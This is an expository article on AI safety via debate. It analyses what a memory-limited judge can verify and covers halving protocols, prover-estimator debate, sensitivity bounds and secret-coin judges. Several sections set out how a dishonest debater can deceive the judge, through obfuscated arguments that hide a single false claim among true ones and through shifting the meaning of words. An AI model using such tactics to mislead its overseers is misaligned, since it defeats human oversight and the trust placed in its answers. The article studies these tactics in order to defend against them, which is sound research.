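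Alice can contradict herself in this debate without the judge noticing. She might say that an entry is 0 and, a thousand rounds later, reach the same entry by another route and say that it is 1. This doesn't matter, because the question fixes the correct value of every entry, so Bob only has to find something false in what Alice is saying now, without holding her to what she said earlier.

### Why it stops at P

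At any point in the debate, the judge's state consists of its notes, its place in the question and its place in its own program. Earlier statements can affect the verdict only through this state, so if two debates leave the judge in the same state, the same continuation would produce the same verdict. The debaters may remember every word, but they also know the judge's state, because the debate is public and the judge follows a fixed rule. The rest of the history doesn't help them.

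We can therefore draw a map of all the states and solve the game backwards:

1. Mark every state in which the judge has just ruled for Alice.
2. Go through the unmarked states. Mark a state where Alice speaks if at least one thing she can say leads to a marked state, and mark a state where Bob speaks if everything he can say does.
3. Repeat step 2 until a pass adds no new marks. Alice can force a win exactly when the starting state has a mark.

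In the five-gate example, solving the game backwards is the same as evaluating the circuit. There are nine places to mark. Bits 1 and 3 of 1010 get marks because they are 1. The first pass marks gate 4, an "or" gate with a marked input. The second pass marks nothing new, so gate 5 has no mark and Bob wins.

If the notes hold c·log n bits, they can take n^c values, and the judge can be reading any of about n positions in the question, so the number of states is polynomial in n. Each pass except the last marks at least one new state, so an ordinary computer finishes in polynomial time. Any problem that debate can settle with this judge is therefore in P.

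The formula game with 1,000 variables and 4,000 clauses shows the size of the reduction. The judge who settled it with 25 bits of notes could reread the transcript, so the transcript was part of the game's state, and a 1,000-bit transcript has 2^1000 possible contents. If the judge can't reread it, there are 2^25 possible notes and 132,000 places in the written-out formula, or about 4 × 10¹² combinations, times the number of instructions in the judge's program. A large computer could work through them all.

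A losing debater might try to keep talking forever. Chandra and colleagues prevent this by giving the judge a counter, and Alice loses if it runs out before there is a verdict. The counter doesn't hurt Alice when she should win, because each of her good moves leads to a state marked in an earlier pass, so she needs no more rounds than there are states. A counter that goes this high fits in a log-space judge's notes, so limiting the debate to polynomially many rounds doesn't change who wins.

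### Pointing to the error, without a record

In the parity example above, Alice wrote down the value of every gate for the string 101101000, including 1 for gate 3 and 0 for gate 4, and Bob won by naming gate 4. A judge who hears the debate once no longer has those two values. Somebody has to repeat them, and if Alice does, she can now say that gate 3 was 0. The judge computes 0 ⊕ 0 = 0 and finds nothing wrong. If Bob protests that she said 1 before, the judge can't tell which of them is right.

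Bob can still object to the new value. If gate 3 is 0, gate 2 must be 1, and then gate 1 must be 0. But gate 1 is bit 1 ⊕ bit 2, and the judge can see from the question that this equals 1. So the judge catches Alice after four checks instead of one. With a string of a million bits it could take 999,999 checks, because Bob can no longer point straight to the error and has to go down the circuit gate by gate again. For a question in P, losing the record makes the debate longer, but the right debater still wins.

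The formula game is different because its variables have no correct values apart from what the debaters said. Take the version in which Alice must set x and z before Bob sets y:

∃x ∃z ∀y: (x ∨ y) ∧ (y ∨ z) ∧ (¬y ∨ ¬z).

Bob wins by setting y to whatever value Alice chose for z. If she sets z true, he sets y true, which makes the third bracket false. When he names that bracket, Alice says she had set z false. The question doesn't fix the value of z, so the judge can't use it to prove her wrong. A judge can note down three values, but if there are 1,000 variables and room for only 25 bits of notes, Alice can lie about almost any move. The PSPACE argument needs the judge to hold the debaters to choices they made freely, which the judge can't do without a record of those choices.

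This is why a little rereading makes such a large difference. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol, the judge needs only about log n look-ups to decide any question in PSPACE, but some of those look-ups are to old moves in the debate. Protocols that rely more on human judgment also depend on the record. In Holland and colleagues' protocol for noisy judgments, the judge rules on one disputed probability, which depends on earlier bits of the calculation, so the judge cannot rule without knowing those bits.

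A debater can also do this with the meaning of words, even when the judge has the full text. In 2019, Barnes and colleagues ran debates on physics puzzles, including one about an iceberg with an air bubble inside. A dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If challenged on the displacement, this debater could say "the iceberg" meant the ice alone, and if challenged on the spilling, that it meant the ice together with the air, because the text didn't specify which.

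Two repairs have been tried. In the first, a debater could number a piece of text and cite it later, and the judge could trust that the citation was accurate. In the second, a debater could question a copy of the opponent as it was when it made the original statement, so the copy would not know which objection was coming. The numbered citations would also help a judge who hears the debate once, because a citation amounts to rereading the one passage that matters.

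A judge without a record can also keep only the claim in dispute, check places it has chosen in secret, receive messages that one debater cannot hear, or keep a short fingerprint of everything said. Coin flips alone are not enough if the debaters can see them. Condon reports in *The Complexity of Space Bounded Interactive Proof Systems* that a log-space judge with public coins and a single speaker is also limited to problems in P.

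### More notes

Both halves of the proof work for any amount of notes from log n bits upwards. With S bits there are about 2^S possible notes, so solving the game backwards takes time 2^O(S). Conversely, S bits are enough for pointers into the table of a program that runs for 2^O(S) steps. So debates with no length limit can settle exactly the questions that a computer can answer in time 2^O(S).

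That version of the law overstates what the judge can do in practice. If the judge keeps 1,000 bits of notes, the debaters could walk through the table of a program that runs for about 2^480 steps, but the walk could also last 2^480 rounds. A more realistic version limits the debate to polynomially many rounds. The judge can still settle everything in P, since the walk for a question in P is only polynomially long. The judge can also settle everything that a computer can answer in about S bits of memory, because halving needs only a few snapshots of the program at a time. *Efficient Interactive Proofs for Non-Deterministic Bounded Space* (Cook and Rothblum, 2023) restates the bound from the 1981 paper. For a program that runs for T steps in S bits of memory, the debate has length of order S·log T and the judge needs O(S) bits.

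If the debate has polynomial length and the judge's notes are polynomial in size, debate can only decide problems in PSPACE, because a computer with polynomial memory can play through every possible debate one at a time.

| Bits of notes | Debate of any length | Debate of polynomial length |
|---|---|---|
| a fixed number, however long the question | only what a machine with fixed memory can settle alone | the same |
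| order of log n (a few dozen for a million characters) | P | P |
| order of (log n)² (a few hundred or more for a million characters) | everything solvable in time n^O(log n) | at least P and everything solvable in about (log n)² memory; at most PSPACE |
| polynomial in n | EXPTIME | PSPACE |

The first row comes from earlier work that Demirci and colleagues cite. A judge with a fixed number of bits of memory can settle the same class of questions with debate as without it. For example, a judge with ten bits of notes can't decide whether an arbitrarily long text reads the same backwards, however skilled the debaters are, because the judge can't keep track of two positions at once.

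This judge seems to need notes of polynomial size to decide all of PSPACE in polynomially many rounds. A judge with S bits of notes can settle only problems solvable in time 2^O(S). If S grows only as a fixed power of log n, that is far less time than PSPACE problems appear to need. But notes of polynomial size can be much shorter than the transcript. In the halving game with 1,000-bit snapshots, Alice writes a million bits, and a few thousand bits of notes are enough.

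### What the judge gains

On its own, a log-space judge can settle only the questions in log-space, but with two debaters it can settle everything in P. The debaters therefore add power only if P is larger than log-space, which is another open problem, as Goldberg notes in the lecture slides *Computational Complexity* (2023). Researchers had proposed the tree evaluation problem as a way to separate the two classes. It now looks less promising, because Asadi and Cleve (2026), in *Polynomial-Time Almost Log-Space Tree Evaluation by Catalytic Pebbling*, solve it in polynomial time and almost logarithmic memory.

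Log-space and PSPACE differ, so P cannot equal both. Therefore, either debate helps the forgetful judge or forgetting makes that judge weaker than one who can reread, and probably both are true.

A limit of P is disappointing for supervising AI, because a polynomial-time judge can settle every question in P without the debaters. The debaters only make up for the judge's limited memory.

But human judges have limited patience and paper, and debate can save them a lot of work. Suppose the question is whether a million-bit string contains an odd number of ones. The exclusive-or gates that compute the answer can be arranged as a tree only 20 levels deep, instead of a chain. At each gate Alice states the values of both inputs, the judge checks that they fit the value she has already claimed for the gate, and Bob picks the input that he says is wrong. After 20 exchanges the judge looks up one bit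 of the string, whereas a judge working alone would have to read all million.

This works because the circuit is shallow. If the length of the debate can grow only as a power of log n, a log-space judge can decide exactly the problems in NC, which Condon defines in these terms. These are the problems that many processors can solve very quickly in parallel. Some calculations in P seem to need their steps done one after another, and nobody knows a short debate for those. A million-step calculation of that kind could need a million exchanges, which would take about 116 days without a break at ten seconds each.

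### Scaling limits and fixed resources

A more basic objection is that complexity classes are the wrong way to describe people. It came up in the comments on Hubinger's 2020 post *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, which ranks proposals for training AI by the hardest class of questions they could answer if training worked perfectly. The post assumes that a human can solve every problem in P and nothing harder.

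One commenter replied that they could solve any SAT logic puzzle with fewer than ten clauses, although SAT is NP-complete, but couldn't multiply a trillion numbers, which is in P. They argued that a complexity class limits how well a method scales, whereas a person runs out of time and memory. Another pointed out that complexity theory describes what happens as inputs keep getting longer, while any real AI system will use a finite number of bits.

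The objection is right about the claim that this judge reaches "exactly P", because that claim is only about how the notes grow with the question. It has less force against the counting argument behind the claim, which applies even to one judge with a fixed amount of memory and a question of fixed length. A judge who can hold seven digits in mind has ten million possible notes. With a question of 10,000 characters, that makes 10¹¹ combinations of notes and place in the question, times the number of instructions in the judge's program. A computer could solve this game by going through all of them, so debate with this judge cannot settle any 10,000-character question that would take a computer much longer than that.

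The counting argument's limit soon becomes too high to matter as the judge's notes get longer. With 266 bits, there are about as many possible notes as atoms in the observable universe (around 10^80). A page of handwriting holds thousands of bits, so the counting argument rules out practically nothing for a judge with a notepad. Time is the tighter limit. At 20 seconds an exchange, an hour allows 180 exchanges. That is enough to settle the output of a circuit with 10²¹ gates if the judge marks the current gate with a 22-digit number on a slip of paper, the circuit is at most 180 levels deep, and it is regular enough for the judge to work out what each gate connects to.

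S is also hard to estimate for a person. In the model, the judge's program is fixed and only the notes change during the debate. A person also remembers some of what was said, often inaccurately, and the first half of a debate may change their idea of what counts as a good argument. All of that belongs in S, and nobody knows how many bits it comes to. The debaters also don't know what the judge has remembered, whereas the proof that debate can solve only problems in P assumes that they can follow the judge's state exactly.

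## A judge who keeps only the claim in dispute

The judge in the halving game can keep notes far shorter than the transcript, because each claim replaces the one before it and only one is in dispute at a time. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the question of how many primes there are below an enormous number such as 2^1000, where there are far too many to list.

### Counting primes by halving

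Alice states how many primes a range contains. She then says how many of them lie in the lower half, and the judge subtracts to find the count her claims imply for the upper half. Bob names the half whose count he says is wrong. The judge keeps only that half and its count, and the debate continues on the smaller range. When the range contains a single number, the judge tests whether it is prime.

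Here is the whole debate for the numbers from 0 to 15. Six of them are prime (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice claims that seven are.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits her count | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0 to 7, 3 in 8 to 15 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 8 to 11, 2 in 12 to 15 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 12 to 13, 1 in 14 to 15 | 14 to 15 |
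| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 for 14, 1 for 15 | 15 |

The judge tests 15, finds that it is 3 × 5, and rules for Bob. Any other way Alice could have split her seven in the first round, such as five and two or six and one, would also have included a wrong count, because the correct counts for the two halves add up to six.

For the primes below 2^1000, the debate lasts 1,000 rounds. If Alice writes every count as a 1,000-bit number, she writes a million bits, or about 300,000 decimal digits. The judge's notes take up only about 2,000 bits, or 600 digits: 1,000 bits for the lower end of the range, 1,000 for the count in dispute, and 10 for the round number, from which the judge can work out the length of the range. While Bob is choosing, the judge also needs Alice's newest count, which takes at most another 1,000 bits. At the end, the judge tests whether a single number of about 300 digits is prime,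 which a laptop can do in well under a second.

As in the walk through a program's table, the judge loses nothing by forgetting the earlier rounds, because arithmetic determines the correct count for every range.

### Halving a long computation

In the version of halving for programs, the judge keeps the snapshots at the two ends of the disputed stretch and the number of steps between them. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, drop the PSPACE theorem's assumption of unlimited computing power for the honest debater, though a dishonest one may still compute without limit. Their program can also stop and ask a person for a judgment, which they model as an oracle with fixed answers. For a deterministic program that takes T steps and uses S bits of memory, they prove that a debate exists with these costs:

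- The honest debater needs time O(T log T).
- The judge needs time O(S log T).
- The judge asks people for a fixed number of judgments, however long the program runs.

An honest Alice runs the program once and takes the midpoints from that run. An honest Bob reruns the disputed stretch in each round, and because the stretch halves each time, he runs about 2T steps in total. The extra factor of log T comes from tracking the program's position in its memory. The judge checks that each of the log T midpoints is a well-formed snapshot, then checks one step of the program, which involves at most one question to a person.

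Suppose a program runs for 2^40 steps (about a trillion) in 10,000 bits of memory. The debate takes 40 rounds, and Alice writes 400,000 bits. The judge holds at most three snapshots, or 30,000 bits, plus a counter. That is enough memory for the judge to run the program alone, but doing so would take a trillion steps and require every human judgment the program calls for. So halving saves the judge time rather than memory, whereas the walk down a circuit in the previous section saves memory but can take a very long time.

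The judge's running time in the best single-speaker protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite is of order S² times a power of log T. Like the single-speaker theorem discussed earlier, this protocol fails if the program consults people.

The debates take human time only when the judge asks a person a question. When a debater needs to know what a person would say, the model predicts it from its training. The paper therefore calls the debates scalable, but the guarantee assumes the predictions are right.

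Halving also fails if the program is random. Suppose a program flips a fair coin 1,000 times and counts the heads, and Alice claims there were 1,000, with 500 after the first 500 flips and 250 after the first 250. Whichever half Bob picks each time, they end up arguing over Alice's claim that a single flip came up heads, which the judge has no reason to call false. Irving and colleagues note that fixing the random choices in advance as part of the question repairs the theorem, but they doubt that real systems could learn to play that version.

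For programs with random steps, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the protocol for noisy judgments described earlier, in which Alice states the probability that a step gives a 1. To keep her from also choosing the outcome, copies of the two debaters each supply a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. The protocol adds the numbers, keeps the fractional part, and sets the step to 1 if the result is no larger than Alice's probability. The result is random even if only one of the two numbers is.

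Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, with an instruction to leave out clearly flawed studies. Alice says three quarters of people would call a certain study flawed, and Bob disputes it. Alice wins if the share of raters who call it flawed is close enough to three quarters.

The debater who is right wins at least 3/5 of the time, and repeating the debate can raise that rate. The number of judgments grows with the square of K, the sensitivity to small errors defined for that protocol, so the savings are large only when K is well below √T. The debaters also have to go through all T steps in order, and the judge still needs the record.

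### Questions with no small state

The judge's memory must be large enough to hold the state of the problem, which is the information needed to continue from a given point. In Go, the state is mostly the board. Each of the 361 points is black, white or empty, so 573 bits can hold any position, however long the game has lasted. Enforcing the rules against repeating an earlier position takes a little more memory. In the formula game, the state is every move so far, so it is as long as the transcript.

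An ordinary program can have a much larger state. A snapshot of a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory can be up to 128 billion bits long, and deployed systems that settle disputes by halving compare fingerprints of snapshots rather than the snapshots themselves. The judge has three options for a program that runs for a million steps and uses 10,000 memory cells, each holding one of 64 possible symbols.

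| Method | Exchanges | Judge's notes | Does the judge need a record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking through the table of the run | up to 1,000,000 | about 64 bits | no |
| Halving | 20 | about 180,000 bits | no |
| Pointing to the error | 1 | about 100 bits | yes, of everything Alice wrote |

Williams's simulation, described earlier, can redo any calculation of t steps in about √(t log t) memory, so in principle halving never needs snapshots much larger than that. But the debaters would have to carry out the new calculation, which can take exponentially longer than the original.

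Legal contracts are a harder case. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use them as their main example because a single misplaced comma has cost companies and governments millions of dollars. The meaning of a clause on page 80 may depend on a definition on page 3 and an exception on page 41. To split the contract in half, Alice would have to summarise everything in the first half that the second half relies on, and the summary could be nearly as long as the original. Pointing to the error works better for contracts, provided the judge can look things up.

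Even when the state is small, the judge needs a short way to name the part in dispute. The judge can name a range of numbers by its two ends, but an arbitrary selection from 1,000 studies takes up to 1,000 bits to specify. Irving and colleagues raise this problem for averages over a large data set, where the debaters would have to describe smaller and smaller subsets in a way people can understand.

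Irving and colleagues also describe how a judge could settle a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long in mathematics the judge has never studied. Bob says that Lemma 23.8 on page 1729 is the first mistake. Alice replies that it follows from Theorem 14.2 by Definition 17.6, and they continue until they disagree about only one small inference. Since Bob said the lemma was the first mistake, he has accepted everything before it and can't move on to another lemma if he loses this one. The judge has to remember only where Bob placed the mistake and the few sentences now in dispute. Irving and colleagues expect this example to make readers uneasy, and they leave open whether people are good at checking inferences that contain words they don't understand.

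### When nobody can find the false half

Halving leaves the hardest work to Bob. He can find the false half by rerunning the program if it finishes in a reasonable time, but checking Alice's count of the primes below 2^1000 would take him about 2^500 steps with the best algorithm Irving and colleagues cite.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains why this also comes up in less extreme cases. A calculation may have a short form that an AI system can follow, while the form that people can check is far too long for the system to write out. The debaters must then explore the long form one branch at a time, and Bob must choose a branch without having seen what is at its end.

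*Debate update* shows how a dishonest debater can exploit this, and calls it the obfuscated arguments problem. RSA-2048 is the published product of two secret primes of about 1,024 bits each. A fast test can show that it isn't prime without revealing its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime anyway, because no number from 2 to its square root divides it. In each round, she splits the range in dispute into two parts and claims that neither contains a factor, choosing the split so that both debaters think the two parts are equally likely to contain one. Bob knows that one of her claims is false. If he could always tell which, his choices would close in on the smaller factor, and after about 1,024 rounds he would have factored the number. If he guesses, his chance of picking the false claim in every round is about 1 in 2^1024.

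In this example Bob could offer a proof that the fast test works, and the judge might see that it is much simpler than Alice's argument. The post also gives a general recipe whose results look less suspicious. To defend a false conclusion F, Alice picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true as far as either debater knows. She claims A, and she claims that A implies F (written A ⇒ F). She then defends each of those with another statement of the same kind, B and C, which gives four claims:

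1. B ⇒ A
2. (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
3. C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
4. (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Claims 1 and 2 together prove A, claims 3 and 4 together prove A ⇒ F, and those two prove F. Exactly one of the four claims is false, but which one depends on facts that Bob doesn't have.

| A | B | C | The false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | true | either | 1 |
| false | false | either | 2 |
| true | either | true | 3 |
| true | either | false | 4 |

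Each claim is equally likely to be the false one. Alice can split every claim again in the same way, and after 20 levels she has about a million claims, only one of which is false. A judge who checks a claim at random will almost always find it true.

An honest argument looks much the same to the judge, because it is also long, every claim the judge checks is true, and the opponent says there must be a mistake somewhere. Barnes, Christiano and their colleagues ran debates on physics questions with human debaters, and report that they could build flawed arguments of this kind for every question they studied. One honest argument had around 30 steps with less than half of it written out, and at the last steps the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side. They did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws, so the evidence that the flawed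 arguments are hard to refute comes mostly from the people who built them.

*Debate update* concludes that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, we can trust only answers to questions in MA. These are the questions whose "yes" answers have a written proof that a polynomial-time judge can check using random coin flips. MA is close to NP, where a single speaker is enough, and is probably much smaller than PSPACE.

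The false claim in an obfuscated argument is hard to find because nearly everything else in the argument is true. Other false claims are easier to attack. Suppose Alice makes up a count of the primes below 2^1000. She doesn't know the true count for either half of the range, so both of her counts are almost certainly wrong, and Bob can challenge either one. After about 970 rounds of halving, the range contains about a billion numbers, and Bob can count its primes himself. From then on, he can find the false half every time.

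### Asking Bob for odds instead of an error

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into sub-claims, but Bob, the estimator, now gives the probability that each one is true instead of saying which one is false. Alice picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. The debate then moves to that sub-claim, and in the last round a person judges the claim that is left.

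In the RSA example, Bob says each half of the range has a 50% chance of containing no factor. Alice picks the lower half and says 50% is too low. She splits that half in two, and Bob gives each part a 75% chance of containing no factor, which is consistent with his first estimate. This continues until the range is small enough to check, and the judge almost certainly finds no factor in it. But by then Bob's estimate is almost 100%, so he is wrong by a tiny amount and Alice earns almost nothing. To earn more, she would have to find a range where Bob's odds are clearly off, which requires knowing something about where the factor is.

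In every round Alice is also rewarded for spotting inconsistencies. If Bob gave a claim a 10% chance of being true, his odds for its sub-claims should imply about 10%. When they don't, Alice gains if she predicted the direction of the change. The possible rewards grow each round, so an honest Alice can more than recover small early losses when Bob's odds are compared with the truth.

Bob could also cheat by spreading his doubt across many sub-claims. Suppose a true claim depends on 100 true sub-claims. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that it is equally likely to be any of them. This denies the claim completely, but he is wrong by only 1% about each sub-claim, so Alice can earn very little by attacking any one of them. The protocol therefore guarantees an honest Alice her reward only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer changes with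 probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ·ε. In this example, ε is 1% and the conclusion always changes, so ρ is at least 100.

For an argument of depth d, an honest Alice's expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1). Against a suitable Bob, any Alice's average reward is at most that amount times the fraction of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error η. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, this minimum for an honest Alice is 1/256. If η is much smaller than 1/256, we can therefore estimate how often Alice is right from her average reward after training.

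One weakness is that Bob needs more computation than Alice, by a factor that includes 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in each round. This term is 64 for two sub-claims and about a billion for ten. The guarantee also covers only the average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong on a particular one. Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, so training has to let Bob adapt to each version of Alice.

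Alice loses the debate if her argument is unstable, even if it is correct and both debaters know it. The paper calls this erring on the side of safety. The main theorem in an earlier preprint had an error because the preprint defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

The judge needs little memory, because the notes at the end of each round contain only the current claim, Bob's probability for it and the running score. In the last round, a copy of Alice with no memory of the debate supplies the evidence that the person will judge, so that she can't tailor it to the earlier rounds.

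### Limiting how much one lie can matter

Chen, Li and Xun later designed a simpler protocol with Brown-Cohen in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and says whether each is true. Her answers have to support the claim by a rule agreed on beforehand, such as "most of them are true". Bob then checks whether the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in her answers, and if it is, she loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random and the debate continues with that one. After d levels, a person judges the last sub-claim. The judge has to remember only the current sub-claim and whether Alice said it was true.

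In the paper's example, an AI agent has written a social science study and claims that a certain statistical assumption is justified. The judge will accept this if most of the 99 published papers in the area are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 of them, or two thirds, meet this standard. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is lying about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, about 1 in 4, of choosing one she lied about.

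If Alice says that 50 papers support the claim, a single lie is enough to change the result, and Bob must check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The same calculation works for any number in between.

| Papers Alice says support the claim | Fewest lies if the claim is false | Chance that one check finds a lie | ρ | Independent checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 | check all 50 instead |
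| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 | 40 |
| 60 | 11 | 18% | 5.5 | 23 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 | 16 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 | 10 |

Here ρ is the fractional block sensitivity mentioned earlier, which also describes stability in prover-estimator debate. It is the smallest total weight the sub-claims can have if every set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion must weigh at least 1. With 66 papers, each gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17. If Bob picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one of the lies that support a false conclusion.

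Bob only needs to know how the argument fits together, not which papers are flawed. This works on every individual question, not just on average. An honest Alice who knows the answers and has a low-sensitivity argument always wins, whatever Bob does. If she lies, the same strategy for Bob works against anything she tries. But if the literature is split 50 to 49, Alice loses whenever the limit on ρ is below 50, even though she is right.

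The protocol needs many debates when arguments are deep. Each paper's correctness may itself need an argument, and a lie has only a 1/ρ chance of surviving to the next level, so a lying Alice has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of losing a single debate. With ρ = 4 and d = 5 levels, that is 1 in 1,024. At that rate, a 99% chance of catching her takes about 4,700 debates, each ending with a human judgment. If Alice instead wrote out the entire argument, with 99 sub-claims at every step, Bob could point to the error and a person would need to judge only once, but she would have to write about 9.5 billion sub-claims.

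Halving gives a much worse result. Both halves of a computation have to be right, so ρ is 2 at each level. A computation of T steps has log T levels, and 2^(log T) = T. If Bob can't tell which half is false, the trillion-step program above takes on the order of a trillion debates, about one per step.

The lower bound described earlier shows that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box. The proof compares two worlds that look the same to Alice and the judge. In one, the 66 papers are all sound. In the other, a random 17 of them are flawed, so any particular paper has only about a 1 in 4 chance of being flawed. Repeating this at each of the argument's d levels reduces the chance that any one question at the bottom reveals the difference to 1/ρ^d. A checker who asks m questions can therefore tell the worlds apart with probability at most m/ρ^d. To be right 90%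 of the time in both worlds, the checker must ask at least 0.8·ρ^d questions, or about 820 in the five-level example. The bound assumes that the questions at the bottom are all different, since otherwise one answer could settle many of them.

Alice can sometimes make an argument less sensitive by adding evidence. Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority. Their protocols have a single speaker and also need the result to hold despite a small share of wrong answers. In software, overlapping tests can keep any single test from deciding whether the code is right.

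It is less clear how to handle claims that one error can overturn. Mathematical proofs are like this, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests requiring the debaters to write them in a form that a computer can check, such as Lean. But a claim that a million lines of code contain no deliberate back door is just as fragile, and a reviewer may have no formal definition of a back door to give the computer. If the debaters don't know where to look, the judge has to read nearly every line.

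## A judge who checks secretly chosen places

A judge with a fixed number of bits of notes can't tell whether a long text reads the same backwards if the debaters can predict everything the judge will do. The task becomes easy if the judge can toss a coin that the speaker can't see. Condon describes the method, which Dwork and Stockmeyer devised for a judge who hears only Alice. The judge secretly tosses a coin, and then Alice recites the text from beginning to end while the judge looks at it one letter at a time. After heads, the judge compares her recitation with the text from left to right, and after tails from right to left.

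If the text is a palindrome, Alice recites it and passes however the coin lands. If the text is abaab, which is baaba backwards, no five letters match both, so whatever Alice says, the judge hears a mismatch at least half the time. With a new toss before each recitation, her chance of passing seven in a row is at most 1 in 128. The judge only has to remember the coin and the number of the recitation, which takes four bits however long the text is.

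If Alice can see the coin, she recites abaab after heads and baaba after tails, and always passes. Dwork and Stockmeyer proved that no protocol lets a judge with a fixed number of bits of notes check palindromes when the speaker sees every toss.

### A computation recited aloud

Without secret coin flips, a log-space judge who hears the debate once can settle only questions in P. Demirci and Say showed in *Checking generalized debates with small space and randomness* (2012) that secret coin flips let this judge settle any question in PSPACE.

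The construction starts with an ordinary debate about a PSPACE question, in front of a polynomial-time judge who can store everything. We can treat that debate as a program that runs for t steps, where t is polynomial in n, and lets Alice or Bob choose what happens next at each step. In the new debate they still make those choices, but Bob also recites a complete snapshot of the program after each step. Every snapshot has exactly t symbols, with blanks filling the unused space. After t snapshots the run ends, and the debaters begin another.

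Before each run, the judge secretly picks three neighbouring cells and compares only those cells in each snapshot with the same cells in the next. A step changes only cells near where the program is working, so if a snapshot doesn't follow from the one before it, the error appears in some group of three neighbouring cells.

Here is one run of a tiny program that decides whether 111 contains an odd number of ones, which it does. The program gives the debaters no choices. The letter E or O marks the program's place and records whether the count so far is even or odd. At each step the program reads the symbol to the right of the letter, writes the new letter over that symbol, and leaves a dot where the old letter was. Bob wants the run to end in E.

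| True snapshot | Bob recites | Cells 1 to 3 | Cells 2 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E111 | E111 | E11 | 111 |
| ·O11 | ·O11 | ·O1 | O11 |
| ··E1 | ··E1 | ··E | ·E1 |
| ···O | ···E | ··· | ··E |

A judge who follows cells 2 to 4 hears ·E1 turn into ··E. An E that reads a 1 has to become an O, so the judge rules for Alice. A judge who follows cells 1 to 3 hears nothing wrong. If Bob had lied at the first step instead, only the judge following cells 1 to 3 would have noticed, and both judges would have noticed a lie at the middle step. Bob can get away with a lie at most half the time.

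In the general case, suppose first that the answer to the question is no. Bob then has choices that make the program reject whatever Alice does, so he can recite honestly, and the judge rules for him with certainty. If the answer is yes, Alice has choices that make the program accept, so Bob has to put a false step into every run. At least one of the t − 2 possible positions exposes it, and the judge catches him with probability at least 1/t per run. Let ε be the chance of error the judge is willing to accept. The judge listens to t · ln(1/ε) runs, with the logarithm rounded up, and rules for Bob only if every run ended in rejection and none contained an error. Bob's chance of lying successfully every time is then at most

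(1 − 1/t)^(t · ln(1/ε)) ≤ ε.

Bob can't change a variable's value as freely as Alice changed her story about z in the formula game. The values are part of the snapshot he has to repeat after every step, so changing one is an error like any other. Alice hears every error Bob makes, but pointing one out doesn't help her, because by then the judge has forgotten the symbols involved. If she told the judge in advance which cells to follow, Bob would hear that too and lie about other cells.

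### What the listening costs

Take t = 1,000 and ε = 1%. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, which rounds up to 5, so the judge listens to 5,000 runs. Each consists of 1,000 snapshots of 1,000 symbols, for a total of five billion symbols. The judge needs only about 80 bits of notes:

- 20 bits for the position it is following and its place in the current snapshot
- 23 bits for the numbers of the snapshot and the run
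- 36 bits for the six symbols it compares, if there are 64 possible symbols

A person reciting 15 symbols a second would need more than ten years. A judge who could reread the transcript and who let Bob point to the error would settle a debate of similar size in a few dozen reads.

The number of symbols rises steeply because t is the running time of the debate, not the memory of the program being debated. For a program that uses s bits of memory, the debate takes on the order of s² steps. Demirci and colleagues work out that the judge needs on the order of s² runs, each with s² snapshots of s² symbols, for a total of s⁶ symbols. If s is 1,000 and we ignore constant factors other than the five, that is 5 × 10¹⁸ symbols. The notes grow only to about 120 bits.

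An honest debater can also lose by making mistakes. Suppose the answer is no, so Bob is honest, but he gets one symbol in a million wrong. He then makes about one mistake per run, and the judge notices each with a probability of at least about 1 in 1,000, so over 5,000 runs he loses more than 99% of the time. If he gets one symbol in a billion wrong, he makes about five mistakes in the whole debate and loses between 0.5% and 1.5% of the time.

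### Why the debaters can't plan around the judge

The map of the judge's states showed that a hear-once judge without secrets can decide only problems in P. It worked because the debaters always knew which state the judge was in. When the judge has secrets, they know only how likely each state is, so Bob has to say one thing that works whether the judge is following cell 12 or cell 900. The position in the game is therefore a list of probabilities, one for each state, and there are far too many such lists to map.

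Demirci and colleagues turn this into a problem about matrices. Each possible statement becomes a matrix of the probabilities that hearing it moves the judge from one state to another. The debaters take turns choosing matrices, and the product of the chosen matrices gives the probability that the judge rules for Alice. Finding the highest probability that Alice can guarantee is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. Unless P equals PSPACE, no polynomial-time algorithm can even estimate it to within a factor of n^c, for any fixed c.

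Secret coins can't take this judge beyond PSPACE if the debate has polynomial length. A computer can play through the debates one at a time, as before. At the end of each debate, it tries every sequence of coin tosses and counts how often the judge would have ruled for Alice. But if the judge's notes can grow polynomially with n and the debate can be exponentially long, the judge reaches EXPSPACE, the questions a computer can answer with exponential memory. Without coins, the same judge reaches only EXPTIME.

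### How many coins it takes

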